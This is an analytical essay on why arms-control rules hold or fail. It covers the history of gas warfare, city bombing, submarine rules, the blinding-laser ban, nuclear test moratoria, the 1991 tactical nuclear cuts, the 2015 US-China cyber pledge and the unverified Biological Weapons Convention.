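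An earlier rule on use had failed even though everyone could see the breach. In 1899 European states had banned projectiles whose sole purpose was to spread asphyxiating gas. On 22 April 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, German soldiers opened 5,730 canisters by hand and released 170 tons of chlorine, which injured or killed 6,000 French troops. When Britain and France protested, Germany replied that the ban covered only projectiles. The canisters were not projectiles, but Germany had already fired gas shells twice, to little effect.

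Britain responded with chlorine a few months later, and both sides were soon firing gas shells. Reciprocity had failed to prevent the first attack and then helped the weapon spread. It may also lead a government to retaliate for a breach that never happened. Scharre and Lamberth think Germany may have acted partly because it feared that France would use gas first. French troops had tried tear-gas grenades in 1914, and American newspapers had wrongly reported that France had a poison-gas shell.

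The restraint mostly held in the Second World War. Many states had declared on joining the Geneva Protocol that it would stop binding them if an enemy used gas, so in practice they had promised not to use gas first. Britain, the United States, Germany and the Soviet Union each had tens of thousands of tons of mustard gas. Yet apart from Japanese attacks in China and a few incidents in Poland, armies did not use gas on the battlefield.

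Scharre and Lamberth attribute this mainly to experience. In 1915 the generals were desperate to break a stalemate and did not know what gas could do. By 1939 they knew that using it would bring retaliation without changing the outcome of a battle. Gas had killed about 90,000 people in the First World War, less than 1 per cent of the dead. British planners intended to meet a German invasion with explosive bombs on the beaches and keep gas for captured ports, where the dockworkers would have no protection.

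The simplicity of the rule also helped. The economist Thomas Schelling observed that "no gas" avoids the questions that "some gas" raises about how much, where and against whom. Enemies could settle on the rule without talking to each other, and each would know at once if the other broke it. Leaders could also keep gas in central depots, so that no junior officer could start a gas war by accident.

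The protection did not extend to people who could not retaliate. China had no chemical weapons when Japan used them there. Nazi Germany did not use gas against powers that could reply in kind, but it murdered people in gas chambers during the Holocaust. In Syria, Bashar al-Assad's government used gas against its own people both before and after it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty with inspectors.

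This pattern fits the theory that fear of retaliation restrains governments, but it may have another cause. People who cannot retaliate often have no gas masks either, so gas is more effective against them. The Iran–Iraq War of the 1980s is harder for the theory to explain. Scharre and Lamberth write that both sides used gas extensively. If so, the prospect of retaliation did not stop the gas attacks once they had begun.

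### Bombed cities and sunken merchant ships

Britain and Germany never used gas on each other's cities, but they bombed them heavily. Both had at first tried to avoid bombing cities. When war broke out in September 1939, President Franklin Roosevelt asked the European governments to promise not to bomb civilians or undefended cities, and Britain, France and Germany agreed.

Germany immediately bombed Warsaw, arguing that a city with air defences was not "undefended". Poland could do little in return and made only one air attack on Germany, against a factory. Hitler was far more careful with Britain, which had a powerful bomber force. He forbade air attacks even on British naval forces unless Britain attacked first. Britain bombed German ships but did not bomb targets on land.

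In Scharre and Lamberth's account, this restraint broke down within a year. German bombers killed about 1,000 civilians in Rotterdam, and Allied newspapers reported 30,000 dead. Britain then began bombing refineries, railways and factories in German cities, so inaccurately that it was in effect bombing the cities themselves. Germany replied with small raids, still officially aimed at military targets. On 24 August 1940, several German crews got lost at night and bombed central London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin, Hitler promised to eradicate British cities, and Germany began the Blitz.

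Everyone could see where the bombs had fallen, but the rule depended on what the crews had been aiming at, which people on the ground could not see. Each government believed it was responding to the other's breach.

The exception for military targets made such mistakes almost inevitable, since ports, factories and railway stations were in cities. Draft rules from 1923, which states never adopted, were meant to deal with this. They allowed an air force to bomb a town near the front line if the troops there were important enough to justify the danger to civilians. The attacker would have made that judgement, and its enemy would have had good reason to dispute it.

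Scharre and Lamberth conclude that accident, miscalculation and emotion caused the escalation, and that neither side simply decided it would gain from bombing civilians. They may put too much weight on accident. Britain had invested heavily in long-range bombers, and the head of its air force, Hugh Trenchard, had claimed that bombing did twenty times as much damage to morale as to property. An air force with such beliefs might well have bombed cities even if no German crew had got lost.

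The rules on submarine warfare had the more basic problem that following them could get a submarine's crew killed. At the start of the First World War, German submarines still mostly followed the rules and warned merchant ships before sinking them. But Britain had been arming its merchant ships since 1913. It told their captains they could treat any approaching submarine as hostile, and later instructed them to ram surfaced submarines.

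In February 1915 Germany responded to a British blockade by declaring a zone around the British Isles in which it would sink merchant ships without warning. That May a German submarine sank the liner *Lusitania*, killing more than 1,000 people, including 128 Americans. The United States protested, and protested again after another sinking. In August Germany ordered its commanders not to sink passenger ships without warning. The visible breach and the anger of a neutral power produced some restraint for a while.

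In January 1917 Germany abandoned the limits, hoping to break the stalemate. The breach was public, so inspections could not have exposed it any further. In April it brought another great power, the United States, into the war against Germany, a heavier penalty than most treaties provide for.

Governments nevertheless reaffirmed the same rules in 1930 and 1936. When war came in 1939, Hitler at first ordered his submarine commanders to obey them. But merchant ships now had radios and could call in warships as soon as a submarine appeared. Within weeks Germany was allowing attacks without warning on some merchant ships. The United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor.

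Scharre and Lamberth suggest that a complete ban on submarines might have worked better. A ban would have been easier to understand and would not have put crews at risk. Britain proposed one at the Washington conference, but France and others refused. Submarines had just shown their military value, which made governments less likely to give them up.

### A ban that costs armies little

The ban on blinding lasers restricts armies much less. The protocol that states adopted in 1995 covers only laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness in people who are not looking through optical equipment. Armies may still use dazzlers, which blind or confuse people temporarily.

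Dazzlers are a cheap and practical substitute for blinding lasers. Vaynman and Volpe report that the Royal Navy carried them in the 1982 Falklands War, and American soldiers later used them at checkpoints and on convoys in Iraq and Afghanistan. One model used on US Navy ships costs roughly $1,000 to $5,000.

A breach of the protocol would be only partly visible. A victim would know that a laser had damaged his eyes, but not whether it was designed to blind. The protocol also permits blinding as a side effect of legitimate military uses of lasers, such as attacks on cameras and other optical equipment.

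In 2018 the United States accused Chinese personnel in Djibouti of injuring the pilots of a military transport aircraft with lasers. Vaynman and Volpe describe the devices as dazzlers. If so, the accusation could be true without showing that China broke the protocol.

So far these exceptions have done little visible damage. As of 2022, no military had fielded a laser weapon designed to blind permanently, although many could have built one. Scharre and Lamberth partly credit the ban's narrowness. They think blinding lasers would have military value, but a dazzler can also put an enemy out of action temporarily, which may be all armies need. The ban has not yet been tested by an army that badly wants to blind permanently.

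## Parallel pledges without a treaty: nuclear tests, tactical weapons and commercial cyber theft

Britain, France and Germany made separate declarations to Roosevelt in 1939, with no common text. Governments have since used matching declarations like these to stop nuclear tests, scrap short-range nuclear weapons and rule out hacking for commercial gain. Scientists have paused research in a similar way, and the United States and China have made parallel statements about AI.

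The government that goes first announces what it will stop, invites its rival to do the same and keeps the right to start again. In *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts*, Eisenhower (1958) offered to stop American nuclear tests for one year from the start of negotiations, unless the Soviet Union resumed its own. The United States would then extend the pause one year at a time, but only if an inspection system was working and other arms control talks were making progress.

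Such pledges are quick to make because nobody has to negotiate a text or win a vote in the US Senate. In 1991 the United States took about three weeks to prepare nuclear cuts, and the Soviet Union responded eight days after the announcement. START I, which the two countries had signed that July, had taken nine years to negotiate.

Parallel pledges can end quickly because withdrawing from a declaration usually requires no notice. This easy exit weakens the incentive to comply, much as a known end date does. Each side also decides for itself what it has promised, so a disagreement about the rule may not surface until one side accuses the other of breaking it.

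### The test moratorium of 1958 to 1961

On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing nuclear weapons if the United States and Britain did too. It had finished a very large test series nine days earlier, and the United States was about to begin one. Richards and Zavales's *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (1996), a history of the early test-ban talks, reports that Eisenhower called the offer a "gimmick". The offer still put Washington under great political pressure, according to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents. Fallout from an American test in 1954 had killed a Japanese fisherman, and many doctors and biologists were warning of genetic damage worldwide.

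Scientists from both blocs met in Geneva that summer and agreed on a monitoring network. Eisenhower then made his offer, and Khrushchev accepted 31 October as the date for talks to begin. All three nuclear powers tested heavily in the two months before the talks.

The moratorium nearly failed in its first week because the Soviet Union kept testing after the talks opened. In his *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* (1958), Eisenhower said that this released the United States from its offer, but that it would not resume testing for the time being. The Soviet tests then stopped. If the United States had responded by resuming its own tests at once, the moratorium would have ended.

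In August 1959 the United States and Britain extended their pledges not to test to the end of the year. Time magazine reported that the Soviet Union announced the next day that it would not resume testing until somebody else did, so Washington would take the blame for going first. Eisenhower let the American pledge lapse anyway. His *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium* (1959) called the United States "free to resume" testing but promised to announce any resumption in advance. It also said weapons research and laboratory experiments would continue.

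From January 1960, the United States was committed only to giving warning before resuming tests, yet the three powers refrained from testing for another twenty months. France, which had made no pledge, exploded its first bomb in February 1960.

The Soviet Union ended the pause on 31 August 1961 and tested in the atmosphere the next day. It cited the French tests and the crisis over Berlin, which Richards and Zavales regard as pretexts. The Soviet pledge, read literally, had already lapsed when France tested, so the resumption was not clearly a breach. In October the Soviet Union exploded the largest bomb ever tested, with a yield of at least 50 megatons.

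Everyone could see these explosions, but the United States had missed or failed to act on the preparations, which must have taken some time. American laboratories had not been allowed to buy cable, in case the purchase looked like a plan to resume testing. The United States carried out a small underground test on 15 September but did not resume atmospheric testing until the following April. A panel led by the physicist Hans Bethe concluded that the Soviet Union had made sizeable gains, including lighter weapons for a given yield, and had done much of the preliminary research during the moratorium.

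Faster detection of explosions would not have removed that advantage. The pause covered only the explosions, the last step of a long process, so a government could prepare to resume testing without breaking its promise.

### What seismographs could and could not see

The Geneva scientists had found tests in the atmosphere and the oceans fairly easy to detect. Both produce sound waves, and atmospheric tests also release radio waves and radioactive debris. A distant observer of a deep underground test may detect only vibrations in the rock, which have to be told apart from those of an earthquake.

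The scientists relied on the direction of the first ground movement to tell explosions from earthquakes. An explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction, so the first wave should move the ground upwards at every distant station, while an earthquake should move it downwards at some of them. But background vibrations often hid the first movement. The scientists also had data from only one underground nuclear test, an American explosion of 1.7 kilotons (equivalent to 1,700 tonnes of TNT) in 1957.

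The British delegate, William Penney, proposed 160 to 170 land stations, supplemented by ships. He thought they could identify 90 per cent of earthquakes as strong as a 5-kiloton explosion. Inspectors would have to investigate the remaining suspicious events, which the Soviet delegates estimated at 20 a year and the Americans at 100.

New American tests in October 1958 made the task look harder. US officials now said the network would reach 90 per cent confidence only at about 20 kilotons. Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, told Congress that the Soviet Union and China had 100 to 500 earthquakes a year that nobody could distinguish from a 5-kiloton explosion. By the early 1970s seismologists knew the true number was close to zero.

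Then the physicist Albert Latter worked out a way to cheat. A bomb that explodes in a large enough cavity, without touching the rock, sends out a much weaker signal, an effect called decoupling. Latter calculated that the signal could be up to 300 times weaker, while a government panel thought a tester could make the yield look about ten times smaller. Soviet delegates asked why a country that wanted an agreement was spending money on ways to evade one.

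Digging the cavity turned out to be difficult. An American project to build one for a 100-ton explosion was expected to take a year and cost $3.2 million. By 1965 the project had spent more than that without starting construction, although the work did not have to be kept secret.

Monitoring improved sharply once researchers began comparing different kinds of seismic wave. Earthquakes produce much stronger waves along the Earth's surface than explosions do, even when the waves through its interior are equally strong. Richards and Zavales judge that by the late 1960s seismologists had the capability Washington had wanted in 1963. The negotiators had relied on estimates that were far too pessimistic.

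### The 1963 treaty drew its line at what outsiders could detect

In 1960 the United States proposed about 20 inspections a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviet Union offered three. In November 1961 Moscow withdrew its offer entirely, saying that the West wanted to send in "NATO spies", according to Time's *Test Ban Chronology*. The two sides moved closer after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when Kennedy asked for eight to ten inspections and Khrushchev offered two or three. By early 1963 the United States was asking for seven and the Soviet Union was offering three.

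Daley describes both figures as political judgements about how much uncertainty each government should accept; no seismologist had calculated either one. Kennedy also had to consider the Senate, which would probably have rejected a comprehensive ban even if Khrushchev had accepted the American number.

On 2 July 1963 Khrushchev said he would accept a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater, and dropped his demand for an accompanying moratorium on underground tests. Negotiators opened talks in Moscow on 15 July and finished the text ten days later. The Partial (or Limited) Test Ban Treaty does not mention verification, because its drafters assumed that national technical means would be enough. It permits underground tests as long as no radioactive debris leaves the testing state's territory. A party must give three months' notice to withdraw.

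The treaty lasted and sharply reduced fallout. France and China refused to sign, but they too eventually stopped testing in the atmosphere. China carried out the last such test in 1980.

The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty did little to slow weapons development. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff supported it only on condition that the United States ran an extensive underground test programme and stayed ready to resume atmospheric tests. Over the next three decades the nuclear powers carried out more than 1,500 underground tests, about one a week. In Downs and colleagues' terms, the treaty was shallow as an arms agreement, though deeper as an environmental measure.

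### Restraint on explosive testing since the 1990s

A new round of parallel pauses began as the Cold War ended. The Soviet Union last tested in 1990, the United States in 1992, and France and China in 1996. That year states adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), which bans every nuclear explosion, however small. It has never entered into force because nine of the 44 states that must ratify it have not, including the United States, China and Russia. Rusten writes in *Preserving the Moratorium on Explosive Nuclear Weapons Testing* (2026) that all five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty have declared moratoria since signing the CTBT. India and Pakistan tested in 1998, and North Korea last tested in 2017.

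Monitoring is far better than it was in 1958. The treaty's organisation already runs more than 300 stations, which detected all six North Korean tests (Mukhatzhanova and Alvira, 2026, *Key Issues for the 2026 NPT Review Conference*). But its inspectors cannot visit a suspicious site until the treaty enters into force.

The pause may have lasted so long partly because the leading nuclear powers give up little by not testing. Rusten notes that every year since 1996 the US secretaries of energy and defence have certified that there is no technical or military need for explosive tests. The United States and Russia have powerful simulations and data from hundreds of past explosions. China has tested far less and would probably learn more if testing resumed, which gives the United States and Russia a reason not to resume it.

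In October 2025 President Donald Trump said he had ordered nuclear weapons tests "on an equal basis" with other countries. His energy secretary, Chris Wright, said within days that the tests would not include nuclear explosions. President Vladimir Putin told officials to prepare options for testing, though Russia said it would test only if the United States did.

The dispute sharpened in February 2026, when US officials accused China of a secret, decoupled test at its Lop Nur site on 22 June 2020. They cited a magnitude 2.75 event recorded by a station in Kazakhstan and said it did not look like an earthquake or mining. China called the accusation an outright lie. The treaty organisation reported two very small events twelve seconds apart (CTBTO, 2026). Its network can identify nuclear tests with yields of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, but these events were far too small for it to determine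 their cause. Rusten adds that they were more than 100 kilometres from the northern edge of the test site.

A rough calculation shows how little the magnitude settles. Seismologists found that, at the main Soviet test site, magnitude m and yield Y in kilotons were related by

m = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ Y.

It is doubtful that the formula holds for such a small event at Lop Nur, but if it did, magnitude 2.75 would mean a yield of about 5 tonnes for a bomb in contact with the rock. If the bomb was in a cavity that made the yield look ten or a hundred times smaller, the true yield would be about 50 or 500 tonnes. The same signal could therefore come from a trivial explosion or a useful weapons test.

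The United States is trying to narrow this gap. On 30 September 2026 it set off chemical explosives in a Nevada tunnel to learn how to recognise decoupled tests, according to the US nuclear weapons agency (NNSA, 2026). It has also been pushing for reciprocal visits to nuclear sites with China, according to *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026). Such visits could provide some of the checks that the unratified treaty cannot.

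As of autumn 2026, no state was openly violating the test ban. The United States had taken no active steps that year to resume explosive tests, although the director of the Arms Control Association, which published *The CTBT at 30* (2026), believed that the White House was still exploring its options. The association's *ACA Responds to Trump’s Reckless Nuclear Testing Remarks* (2025) estimates that a full underground test would take at least 36 months to prepare, while Jill Hruby, a former head of the NNSA, told RFE/RL that it would take "months to a few years". Rivals would probably notice work on that scale, which would give them more warning than the United States had in 1961.

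### Tactical nuclear weapons in 1991 and 1992

Tactical nuclear weapons are meant for use on or near a battlefield, and include artillery shells, short-range missiles, mines and torpedoes. On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would scrap all of its roughly 2,150 ground-launched tactical warheads. It would also remove tactical nuclear weapons from surface ships, attack submarines and naval air bases, but keep some bombs for aircraft in Europe. He asked the Soviet Union to do the same.

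On 5 October the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, promised to destroy nuclear artillery shells, nuclear mines and the warheads of short-range missiles, and to take tactical weapons off ships. The following January Boris Yeltsin, by then president of an independent Russia, confirmed these pledges and extended them, promising to destroy a third of Russia's sea-based tactical warheads, half of those for anti-aircraft missiles and half of those for aircraft.

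These announcements became known as the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives. By May 1992 Moscow had moved the tactical warheads in the other former Soviet republics to Russia, and in July Bush announced that the American withdrawal was complete. One widely quoted estimate is that the two sides took 17,000 weapons out of service. The figure is uncertain because the two governments exchanged no baseline data. Outside estimates of the Soviet stockpile in 1991 ranged from about 15,000 warheads to more than 20,000.

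Both governments had strong reasons to cut their tactical nuclear weapons anyway. Hardliners had tried to overthrow Gorbachev in August 1991, and the Soviet Union was breaking up with thousands of small, portable warheads scattered across its republics. Moscow and Washington both wanted those warheads under Moscow's control. American short-range weapons in West Germany had been meant for use against a Soviet invasion, but after German reunification many of their likely targets lay in friendly countries. Naval commanders found nuclear weapons a burden on ships that were unlikely to use them.

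The initiatives still changed behaviour, at least its timing. Bush's announcement gave Gorbachev a reason to act quickly and political cover against his own generals. Negotiating a treaty might have taken until after the Soviet Union dissolved.

The lack of checks mattered more once the emergency had passed. In 2000 the Russian foreign minister, Igor Ivanov, said Russia had nearly finished destroying its ground-based tactical warheads. In 2004 a US assistant secretary of state, Stephen Rademaker, said he was concerned that Russia had not fully carried out its commitments. Russian officials replied that the pledges were goodwill gestures that created no legal obligation, and that Russia had largely fulfilled them.

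Nobody outside Russia could establish whether it had fully kept its pledges on tactical nuclear weapons. It is easier to tell whether a ship has stopped carrying nuclear weapons than to count the warheads in a guarded depot. More recent Western estimates put Russia's remaining tactical arsenal at 1,000 to 2,000 warheads. If they are roughly right, Russia did most of what it promised, even if it kept some weapons it had said it would destroy.

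Russia's interests had also shifted, since tactical nuclear weapons became more useful to it as its conventional forces weakened and NATO expanded. In 2018 the United States reconsidered part of its own restraint and proposed a new nuclear-armed cruise missile for the navy, a kind of weapon that Bush had taken off ships and submarines.

### The 2015 pledge against stealing trade secrets

On 25 September 2015 President Barack Obama and President Xi Jinping announced that neither government would carry out or knowingly support the theft of trade secrets by hacking in order to help its companies. The pledge did not cover ordinary espionage. It allowed a Chinese agency to steal the designs of an American fighter aircraft for military use, but not to pass the same files to a Chinese manufacturer for commercial gain. An outsider who detected the theft might not know whether the files had been used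 for military or commercial purposes.

The two sides started from unequal positions, because the United States was demanding a change. In May 2014 it had indicted five Chinese military officers for hacking American companies. In April 2015 Obama signed an order allowing sanctions on foreign hackers and on companies that profited from them. Newspapers reported in late August, just before Xi's state visit, that his administration was preparing to use the order against Chinese firms. Xi sent a senior security official to Washington in early September, and the two sides reached their understanding within weeks.

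The following June the security firm FireEye reported 262 break-ins since early 2013 by 72 groups that it believed were based in China or served Chinese state interests. The number of break-ins had fallen by about 90 per cent in two years. But the decline had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge, and FireEye treated the pledge as one of several influences.

One rival explanation is Xi's reorganisation of the Chinese armed forces. He was tightening central control and fighting corruption, which made it riskier for military hackers to steal secrets for private clients. At the end of 2015 he placed much of the military's cyber work under a new Strategic Support Force. The American indictments and public exposure of hacking groups may also have made China more careful.

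The timing favours these explanations for the early part of the decline. The pledge could still have kept the numbers low afterwards, or the threat of sanctions could have changed behaviour before any pledge was made. Comparison with countries that had no such pledge does not settle the question, because China made a similar promise to Britain in October 2015 and joined a pledge by the G20 group of large economies that November. FireEye could also count only the intrusions it found, so it would have missed hackers who had become better at hiding.

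By 2018 US officials were saying China was breaking its promise. The US trade representative reported in March that commercial hacking had continued. In November Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, said China had gone well beyond the agreement's limits, although he accepted that hacking had dropped sharply after 2015. In December the United States indicted two men, alleging that they had worked with China's civilian intelligence service to steal from companies in at least a dozen countries. China denied the accusations.

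American officials saw the hacking move from the armed forces to the civilian service and its contractors, which fits the idea that reorganisation explains at least part of the earlier fall in hacking. The incentives had also changed, because the United States had begun a trade war in 2018 and companies already facing tariffs had less to lose from the penalties that had helped produce the pledge.

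### What wore the pledges down

The first test moratorium ended because the Soviet Union decided it had more to gain from testing and said so publicly, not because anyone was caught cheating. The cyber pledge also weakened as relations between its parties worsened, and Russia's interest in tactical weapons grew after its pledge. Better monitoring might have given earlier warning in all three cases, but it would not have restored the original bargains.

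The current dispute over nuclear testing is different because the lack of inspections is itself doing harm. A seismic event too small to interpret has given one government a reason to threaten tests of its own. Nobody has shown that China broke its pledge, but China could not easily prove its innocence even if it wanted to. Governments usually keep such pledges so that others will too, but in this case one could resume testing because it wrongly believes the other already has.

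The pledges also differed in how easily a government could reverse them, because they required different things. Hackers can resume commercial theft the next day, and a state that has kept its test site ready can resume nuclear testing within months or years. But a government that has destroyed thousands of warheads has to build new ones. This may be why the 1991 cuts have outlasted the political conditions that produced them, even though neither side could verify what the other had destroyed.

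## Why most states have kept the Biological Weapons Convention

Like the pauses in nuclear testing, the ban on biological weapons owes much to a unilateral declaration. On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up these weapons, destroy its stocks and limit its research to defence. He did not make this depend on what the Soviet Union did. The Biological Weapons Convention, the first treaty to outlaw a whole class of weapons of mass destruction, followed in 1972. It now has 189 members but still has no inspectors.

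### How the ban came to have no inspectors

In 1968 Britain suggested dealing with biological weapons separately from chemical ones, and in July 1969 it presented a draft treaty in Geneva. Governments would want inspections before they gave up chemical weapons, because armies had used them and still kept them as a deterrent, but few governments relied on biological weapons.

British officials accepted that nobody could verify a ban on biological weapons in the usual sense, because the same laboratories could be used for medicine or war. Their draft relied instead on investigating suspected violations. A state that suspected a biological attack could ask the UN Secretary-General to investigate, and complaints about secret stockpiles would go to the Security Council.

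Nixon endorsed the draft's aims on the day he renounced the weapons. He said they had "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences", and the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. American officials still thought germ weapons could be useful. Field trials in the 1960s had suggested that they could work over large areas, and the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson argued that the United States had no interest in showing poorer countries a cheap way to kill on a nuclear scale. The administration also faced protests over its use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam. Nixon presented the decision as an example to others. *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), a disarmament researcher's post on the blog The Trench, quotes his hope "to contribute to an atmosphere of peace and understanding".

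The Soviet Union opposed a separate biological treaty until March 1971, then offered a draft that did not provide for investigations by the UN Secretary-General. Britain and the United States accepted this weaker version. They might have waited a long time if they had held out for inspections, since governments did not finish negotiating the Chemical Weapons Convention, which includes them, until 1992.

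The convention required little change from its two Western sponsors, because Britain had abandoned its offensive programme in the 1950s and Nixon had ended the American one more than two years before the signing. If the convention changed behaviour, it did so mainly in states that would otherwise have started or continued a programme, and those states are hard to identify.

### What members can do instead of inspecting

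Article I bans biological agents and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. It also bans equipment designed to deliver them as weapons. Defining the ban by purpose kept it from going out of date, as a list of agents would have. Richard Guthrie, who reports on the convention's meetings, explains in *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (CBW Events, 2026) that the definition covers even diseases and toxins nobody has yet discovered.

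The drawback is that outsiders can't observe what the work in a laboratory is for. Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, notes that the equipment and processes used to make a medicine can also be used to make a weapon. A visitor might see everything in a laboratory and still not know whether its work was legal.

Members who suspect a breach can ask for consultations under Article V. Cuba did so in 1997, when it accused the United States of spreading a crop pest, and Russia did so in 2022 over American-supported laboratories in Ukraine. Neither consultation produced an agreed finding.

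Article VI allows a state to complain to the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation. Russia made the first such complaint in 2022, after its consultation failed. Only China joined Russia in voting for an investigation. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained.

Since 1987 members have also exchanged yearly reports, called confidence-building measures. These cover high-security laboratories, biodefence programmes, unusual outbreaks, vaccine plants, relevant laws and past weapons programmes. For most of that time, fewer than half the members reported in any given year, and the share has only recently risen to somewhat more than half. Nobody has the job of checking whether the reports are true, and in 2022 the convention had three permanent staff.

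Fluegel calls the result "a gentleman's agreement with diplomatic trappings".

### The protocol that collapsed in 2001

Iraq's biological weapons programme, which became a major concern during the 1991 Gulf War, led members to reconsider verification and ask a group of government experts to study it. According to *Back to the Future for Verification in the Biological Disarmament Regime?* (Revill, Borrie and Lennane, 2022), the experts assessed 21 possible measures and reported in 1993 that combinations of them would strengthen the convention. They also warned that some of the technology had shortcomings.

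From 1995 to 2001 an Ad Hoc Group of members held 24 sessions to negotiate a legally binding protocol. Under the main proposals, states would declare their most relevant facilities, accept visits to them and allow investigations of suspected breaches. Borrie was a diplomat for New Zealand in these talks, and Lennane was one for Australia. The last full draft still had more than 1,000 pairs of square brackets, which diplomats put around wording they have not agreed on.

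In 2001 the chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, proposed a compromise text. Several states, including China, Iran and Cuba, wanted to keep negotiating from the longer draft. In July the United States rejected the protocol altogether, and the talks collapsed.

Washington's main argument was that the protocol would create false confidence. A government could hide illegal work at an undeclared site, or stop it before a visit, and then use the clean report as evidence of innocence. Supporters replied that nobody would have to treat a clean report as proof. They argued that governments would still have their own intelligence, and that a government that cheated would have to work harder to hide it.

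Both sides of the debate over a verification protocol could cite Iraq. UN inspectors kept investigating unexplained imports until Iraq admitted in 1995 that it had run an offensive biological weapons programme. But this took four years, and the inspectors had powers that Iraq had accepted only after losing a war. The protocol would have given its inspectors much weaker powers.

Even weak checks can deter some cheating. In the simple model described earlier, a one-in-nine chance of detection each year is enough to deter a patient state that would gain moderately from cheating, but not one that expects to gain far more. An official who wanted proof of compliance would probably see such a system as useless, because it would miss eight cheats out of nine each year.

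American drug and biotechnology companies feared that inspectors would steal their commercial secrets. Supporters of inspections could point to the chemical industry, which had accepted them under rules that let a plant shield confidential equipment and documents. Revill and colleagues quote a former UN inspector, Nikita Smidovich, who thought chemical companies had agreed partly out of "historical guilt" about their part in chemical weapons. Biotechnology companies had no such history and never accepted routine inspections.

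The United States also wanted to protect its biodefence work, because inspectors might learn from tests of vaccines and detectors which attacks it could not stop. But secret defensive work can look like preparation for an attack. In September 2001 the *New York Times* revealed that American agencies had tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomb and built a small germ factory from commercially available parts to see whether terrorists could do it. Officials called both projects defensive, but they would probably have suspected a breach if another country had done the same in secret.

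The United States ended the effort to add verification to the convention, but it was not the only obstacle. Revill and colleagues write that other major powers shared some of its concerns, and that most Western governments had already replaced the word "verification" with softer phrases about confidence.

### Why governments may have held back anyway

Many soldiers have doubted that germ weapons are much use. In the First World War, German agents infected livestock on its way to the Allies, but Lele (2025), in *50 Years of the Biological Weapons Convention*, judges that the loss of a few thousand animals had little effect on the war. *Trump-Xi Summit*, a September 2026 article by Nathan Paxton of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), describes biological weapons as unpredictable and slow compared with other weapons. A disease that takes days to develop is little help in an attack that has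 to succeed within hours.

Such doubts have not always stopped states from developing biological weapons. Several European countries developed them in the 1930s and 1940s, and Japan used them in China. The Soviet Union ran an enormous secret programme after joining the convention.

Governments may also hold back for fear that an epidemic would spread to their own side. This can explain restraint only over diseases that spread easily between people, and the convention also covers many agents that do not.

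Nuclear weapons are a more reliable way to threaten a rival's cities, which helps explain why Britain and the United States gave up biological weapons. But the Soviet Union had thousands of nuclear warheads and still wanted biological weapons. Most members of the convention have no nuclear weapons, although some have allies that do.

The stigma attached to biological weapons also helps explain why most states have kept the convention. Most governments with nuclear weapons publicise them, but no government now admits to having biological weapons. A government that has to hide a weapon can't easily use it to deter anyone, so stigma makes the weapon less valuable. But stigma can also lead a government to hide its programme instead of ending it.

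Article IV requires members to prohibit and prevent biological weapons within their territory. Britain passed a law for this purpose in 1974 and the United States in 1990. A 2004 Security Council resolution requires every state to have laws that keep such weapons from terrorists and other private groups. These laws can stop a company or a rogue scientist, but a government with a secret programme is unlikely to prosecute itself. A law might still make its scientists more willing to refuse the work or report it.

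These explanations imply different patterns of behaviour:

- If the weapons are not worth having, states outside the convention, such as Israel, Egypt and Syria, should abstain about as often as its members.
- If nuclear weapons are a substitute, states should become more interested in germ weapons when they lose a nuclear ally or give up a nuclear programme.
- If stigma or law matters, government archives should show officials turning down germ weapons that they believed would work.

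The American decision to give up biological weapons in 1969 is one of the best documented, but it still can't be traced to a single cause. Officials believed that the weapons might work, that nuclear weapons made them unnecessary, that other countries might copy them, and that giving them up would be popular.

Any such comparison also requires knowing which states have offensive programmes. The US government has accused Russia and North Korea of having them, which both deny. Nobody knows how many other programmes have escaped notice. If outsiders discover 40 per cent of secret programmes, for instance, three remain hidden for every two they find.

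The compliance rate also depends on which states one counts. Suppose that only 20 of the 189 members have both the laboratories and a serious motive to build germ weapons, and that three of those 20 are cheating. The three would make up less than 2 per cent of all members but 15 per cent of those whose restraint matters most. Most members have almost certainly kept the convention, but partly because most would never have wanted the weapons.

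In CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), Guthrie credits the convention with a major part in keeping biological weapons from spreading as widely as many commentators had feared. The weapons do seem to have spread less than feared, but it is much harder to show that the convention was the cause, since their low military value would have produced the same result.

### Whether new biology removes the old reasons

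If governments have held back because germ weapons work badly, advances in biology could undo their restraint. Revill and colleagues warn that gene editing might correct important limitations of past weapons. Zakaria and Naik (2025), in *Strengthening compliance and verification under the Biological Weapons Convention*, add that scientists can now turn seemingly harmless organisms into dangerous ones. A weapons programme might no longer need a large, specialised plant, because a network of small laboratories with AI design tools could do some of the work, which would make the programme easier to hide.

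The usual reply is that using a germ weapon remains difficult even if designing one becomes easier. A government still has to produce the agent reliably, keep it effective, deliver it and protect its own people. Its commanders also have to trust a weapon that they can hardly test realistically without risking exposure. Computers can help with some of these tasks, but they cannot remove the delay between infection and illness or stop an epidemic from crossing borders.

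This reply is more convincing for war between armies than for covert attacks. A government that wanted to sabotage a rival's farms or cause panic might not mind slow results that were hard to predict. Revill and colleagues include covert, localised attacks among the dangers that members now have to consider.

A government may also start a programme because it wrongly believes that its rival has one. Paxton thinks competition over AI could make this mistake more likely. If the United States tries to keep China from obtaining powerful AI, Chinese leaders may suspect other hostile plans, including biological ones, whatever Washington says. American biodefence research would then look more threatening to them, and China's response could alarm the United States.

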